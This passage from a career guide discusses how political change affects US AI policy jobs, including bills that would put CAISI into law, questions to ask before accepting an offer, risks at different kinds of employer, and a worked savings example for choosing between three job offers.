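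Staff below the director, by contrast, could keep their jobs and their subject but lose the right to publish and gain a second set of superiors. Someone choosing between two testing jobs should therefore ask who approves the release of results, and whether that person works in the agency or above it.

### Bills to put the body into law

Lutnick could change CAISI's name and task list by announcement because no statute fixed either. Members of both parties have tried to change this, and by late 2026 there were three main proposals.

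The Senate proposal, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would authorise CAISI at NIST to promote voluntary standards. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced it with another co-sponsor from each party, as Young's office announced on 26 February in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). A Senate committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote in 2024, MeriTalk reports, but it did not become law.

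In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a broad draft AI bill two days after Trump's June order. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, which gives opponents a reason unrelated to CAISI to resist it.

Obernolte's narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026). Roll Call reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called insufficient for the number of tasks involved. He proposed $100 million and removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the body could hire, but withdrew both amendments because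 nobody yet knew the right figures. The limit on experts could matter as much to job seekers as the budget.

An authorisation does not itself provide money, which Congress would still have to appropriate.

A statute would not necessarily protect the director either. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. The law would make it much harder for a new administration to abolish the office, but a director in Burns's position could still lose the job because of a disagreement between Commerce and the White House.

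By mid-November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the narrower bill after the committee vote. Any of these proposals that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as Young and Cantwell did with theirs.

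## How to choose, keep or leave an AI policy job when priorities may change

Congress may take years to establish CAISI in law, and people have to make decisions about jobs there and elsewhere in AI policy before then. Asking five questions before accepting an offer will reveal most of a job's exposure to political change.

### Five questions to ask before accepting

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
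|---|---|---|
| What authorises the work? | A statute that names the task | Only an executive order or a department head's announcement |
| Who funds it? | Money Congress has already appropriated, or a grant that covers the whole appointment | A budget request, or a grant that ends first |
| What protects the post? | One year's probation, ending well before the next inauguration, and a job outside Schedule Policy/Career | A two-year trial period, a short term, or a job category that nobody will confirm in writing |
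| Who can redirect the work? | One named superior inside the agency | Several offices that each claim authority |
| Can staff publish their results? | A written review procedure and recent publications | Case-by-case approval from above the agency |

Few jobs will have good answers to all five questions. A bad answer is usually a reason to plan for the job ending, and only occasionally a reason to turn the job down.

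Applicants should check a programme's legal basis, even if the programme is old or prestigious. The Presidential Management Fellows Program had prepared future leaders of the civil service for decades, but it rested on regulations that OPM could withdraw. In February 2025, Trump told OPM to begin withdrawing them (White House, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, 2025). By March, agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025).

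Employees should keep any written answers about job protection, along with the papers that show when their probation began and how long it lasts, because these records can matter later. At the Commerce Department, a few weeks' difference in start dates decided which dismissed staff got an offer to return.

A new recruit should plan around what staff can publish now, even if that may change. According to ABC News, members of Congress began to question CAISI's halt to public reports in August 2026, but their questions did not end it. An applicant for a testing job could ask whether staff may at least publish their methods, since later employers could then read some of their work.

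Applicants for senior posts should also think about how their record will look. Burns apparently lost the CAISI directorship because of a past employer.

### How the risks differ between employers

Federal agencies offer the widest choice of work, and most of their jobs are career posts. White House jobs are less secure, and political appointments there often end well before the administration does, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers with a large social benefit.

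Congressional staff jobs depend on who wins a seat or a majority, not on who is president. Staff nearly always work for one party, and long-term job security is rare, but they can advance quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Committee staff usually do more of the work on legislation than the staff of individual members, and the committee's majority sets the agenda.

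State jobs are easier to get than federal ones and often bring more responsibility early on. Some last only for a legislative session, and others end when a legislator retires or loses a seat to redistricting. State AI work is also at risk from Washington, because Congress can override state law. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. That December, Trump issued an order aimed at weakening such laws through lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and a national framework. If a state AI law were overridden or struck down, the staff who enforce it would still be state employees but would no longer have that law to enforce. Applicants therefore have reason to ask whether the office has other duties, such as consumer protection, that would keep its staff busy.

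Contractors do research and analysis for agencies, and many people work for one while their party is out of power. The research organisation RAND is the best-known example. These jobs are still exposed to federal decisions, because an agency can cancel its contracts. Early in 2026 the Treasury cancelled its contracts with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton after losing "confidence" in it, as FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* mentions. A job funded by several clients is safer than one that depends on a single contract.

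Think tanks and advocacy groups depend on donors and can close faster than an agency. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington non-profit that pressed Congress for AI safety laws, condemned the planned cuts at NIST. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, pointed out that the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety. Most of NIST's experts on catastrophic risk had therefore just arrived from the private sector, and a cut aimed at probationary staff would fall on them.

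Within months the Center itself ran out of money. Green-Lowe warned that it would have to shut unless it found new funding within 30 days, and Kraus announced in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that it was closing after two years. NIST's technical staff, on whose behalf the Center had protested, seem to have escaped the March dismissals, so their jobs proved more secure than those at the Center. Donors may have doubted the Center rather than its cause, but its employees lost their jobs either way. Anyone considering a donor-funded job should ask how many donors the organisation has and how many months of spending its reserves would cover.

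### What 80,000 Hours advises

In February 2025 a federal employee with almost four years in AI governance asked 80,000 Hours whether to stay. The employee had doubted the job's usefulness even before the change of president, and was considering moving to the Department of Agriculture, a company or a non-profit. The adviser replied in 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* that staying could be worth it, if possible, because federal AI policy might be the most important way to reduce catastrophic AI risks in the near future. The government had few people who understood those risks well, and the adviser thought this shortage could get worse. The adviser also thought an employee without a leadership post could still contribute a lot.

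The adviser also warned about burnout and told the employee not to stay in a job that had become unbearable. The adviser suggested think tanks and research institutes instead, though other departing officials would be competing for the same posts. The adviser was less keen on the move to Agriculture, doubting that it would be more stable than the rest of government, and Agriculture did make some of the largest cuts of early 2025. The adviser's expectation that government would gradually settle down has proved less accurate, at least for CAISI's leadership.

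In its guide to the US policy landscape, published in November 2025 and updated since, 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to build career capital (the skills, knowledge, contacts and reputation that help them get and do later jobs), even if their first post has little to do with AI. It counts flexibility as part of this capital and warns that party ties can reduce it. A donation, an internship with a member of Congress or even registering with a party can help a candidate with one party and hurt them with the other, especially for posts with strict political vetting.

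80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, is more cautious about government jobs. It lists low job security and high turnover among the drawbacks, and generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior one usually takes a long time. This advice is compatible with the February 2025 answer, since that employee had already put in nearly four years. It is harder to reconcile with the review's claim that people in fairly junior roles can make a big difference because decision makers defer to experts. Both can be true of different offices, so an applicant for a junior post should find out who would read the work and whether they usually act on it.

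All this advice puts social impact first. A person with debts or children may reasonably give more weight to a steady income.

Some of the routes the 2026 review recommends have also closed. It still names the Presidential Management Fellowship as a way into the White House, although the programme's website carries a termination notice. OPM has issued final regulations ending the programme, and cut its length from two years to one so that the remaining fellows could move into other appointments.

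The Presidential Innovation Fellowship, which the review recommends alongside it, is still running. In April 2026 the programme chose 17 technologists to spend a year at ten agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). GSA says the class will work on "key Administration and priority projects", so an applicant who wants to work on AI safeguards should ask about the project before accepting. Non-profits run two other fellowships that 80,000 Hours suggests, Horizon and TechCongress. A president can't end these by order, but they depend on donors and on offices willing to host fellows, so applicants should confirm the next intake before planning around it.

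### Broad skills or early specialisation

A policy window is a short period in which a previously blocked change becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years. 80,000 Hours concludes that people who wait for a window to open before taking up a subject may be too late. It also advises staying flexible, because nobody knows which institutions will matter in five years. These two pieces of advice are in tension, since specialising in one subject leaves less time to build broader skills.

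How to divide time between specialising in AI and building general career capital depends on when the important decisions will come. 80,000 Hours recommends that people who expect them within three to five years specialise sooner, through a short or part-time master's degree, a fellowship or a job in Congress. It thinks a doctorate, which can take six years or more, is rarely worth the time for a policy career. It still advises most people to build some general career capital, unless they are very confident that AI will match human abilities in every area by 2027 or earlier.

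Recent events support specialising early, though it is safer to specialise in a task that several employers need, such as evaluating models or drafting legislation, than in a single rule. When Trump turned to voluntary model testing in June 2026, people who could already evaluate models were ready to do that work, while someone who had begun a six-year doctorate on the day he revoked Biden's order still had more than four years left. But specialising early in Biden's compulsory reporting rules did not help.

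### When to stay and when to leave

Angelica Quirarte, the Talent Surge recruiter, was willing to serve either party, but that was not enough to make her job workable. Bennett reports that she had held senior posts in California's state government under different administrations and considered most of her work non-political. She had meant to stay under Trump and keep improving federal hiring and AI training, but she resigned after 23 days because people were "operating out of fear" and, in her view, couldn't make good policy that way.

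Elizabeth Kelly left the AI Safety Institute in early February 2025, a year after becoming its first director, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Her experience of working with AI companies, including Anthropic, was still valuable outside government. But given what happened to Burns, working at Anthropic might make it harder to return to government under the present administration.

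Charles Worthington stayed much longer. He joined the government in 2013 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, helped found the US Digital Service, and moved in 2017 to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where he became chief technology officer and chief AI officer. He had served through three changes of president when he left in March 2026, after nearly nine years at the VA, according to FedScoop's *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs agency*. By then his team had more than 100 people and the department listed 367 uses of AI. He wrote only that "the time is right" and did not immediately announce a new job, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure* (2026).

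Like Worthington, Zach Whitman of GSA stayed on as chief AI officer after Biden left office. He was among the first named after Biden's order, according to FedScoop's *Zach Whitman*, and still held the post in 2026, when he was working on USAi, a chatbot service that agencies share. The council lists that Denford and colleagues compared show a complete turnover, but they cover only some chief AI officers. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings. Worthington and Whitman worked on putting AI into use, which both Biden and Trump wanted. An official who writes limits on AI has less reason to expect the same continuity.

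Staying also raises a moral problem if the work becomes useless or harmful. 80,000 Hours warns that people in government can do damage by giving the impression that someone is managing the risks of AI when nobody is. A tester whose superiors tone down the findings could help create that impression. But if the tester resigns, the replacement may know less or object less. Someone in this position should consider who would do the work next and whether managers still act on any of it.

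It helps to decide, while the job is still going well, what would be reason enough to leave. An employee might plan to leave if told to alter a finding, or after a year in which nobody used their work. Carrying out that plan is very hard without savings, though.

### Three offers and a savings account

Finding the next job can take a long time. *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers*, a May 2026 commentary in Nextgov/FCW, cites New York Times reporting that most former staff of the US Agency for International Development were still out of work a year after it closed. AI specialists should do better, because demand for them is growing, whereas much of the work in foreign aid vanished at once. Still, it would be unwise to count on finding a job in three months.

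In this invented example, an analyst has three offers, each starting on 1 March 2027: a two-year federal term, a post with a congressional committee, and a job at a think tank. She has $24,000 in savings. If she became unemployed, she would spend $4,000 a month and receive no severance pay or benefits, so her savings would last six months. A nine-month job search would require $36,000, which is $12,000 more than she has.

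She would face that gap if she lost any of the three jobs in the first few weeks. If the job lasts longer, she can start saving to close it.

| | Federal term | Committee post | Think-tank job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption: why and when the job ends | Term expires, 28 February 2029 | Party loses its majority, 3 January 2029 | Grant runs out, 31 August 2028 |
| Assumption: amount saved each month | $1,000 | $500 | $750 |
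| Result: full months worked | 24 | 22 | 18 |
| Result: total savings when the job ends | $48,000 | $35,000 | $37,500 |
| Result: balance after a nine-month search | $12,000 | –$1,000 | $1,500 |

The federal term leaves her best off and is the only one of the three that would pay for a year's job search, which costs $48,000. But she might spend the whole term without an established employee's right of appeal. If the agency dismissed her after six months, she would have $30,000 and be $6,000 short.

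The committee post looks worst in the table, but saving another $50 a month would close the gap, so money alone is a poor reason to refuse it. The party tie is a more serious drawback because it could follow her for years. It is probably worth accepting if she expects Congress to pass major AI legislation before the 2028 election. If she would rather test models under whichever party is in power, the federal term suits her better, provided the agency lets her publish. If it doesn't, the think tank would give her public work to show the next employer, and she should start looking for her next job several months before the grant ends.
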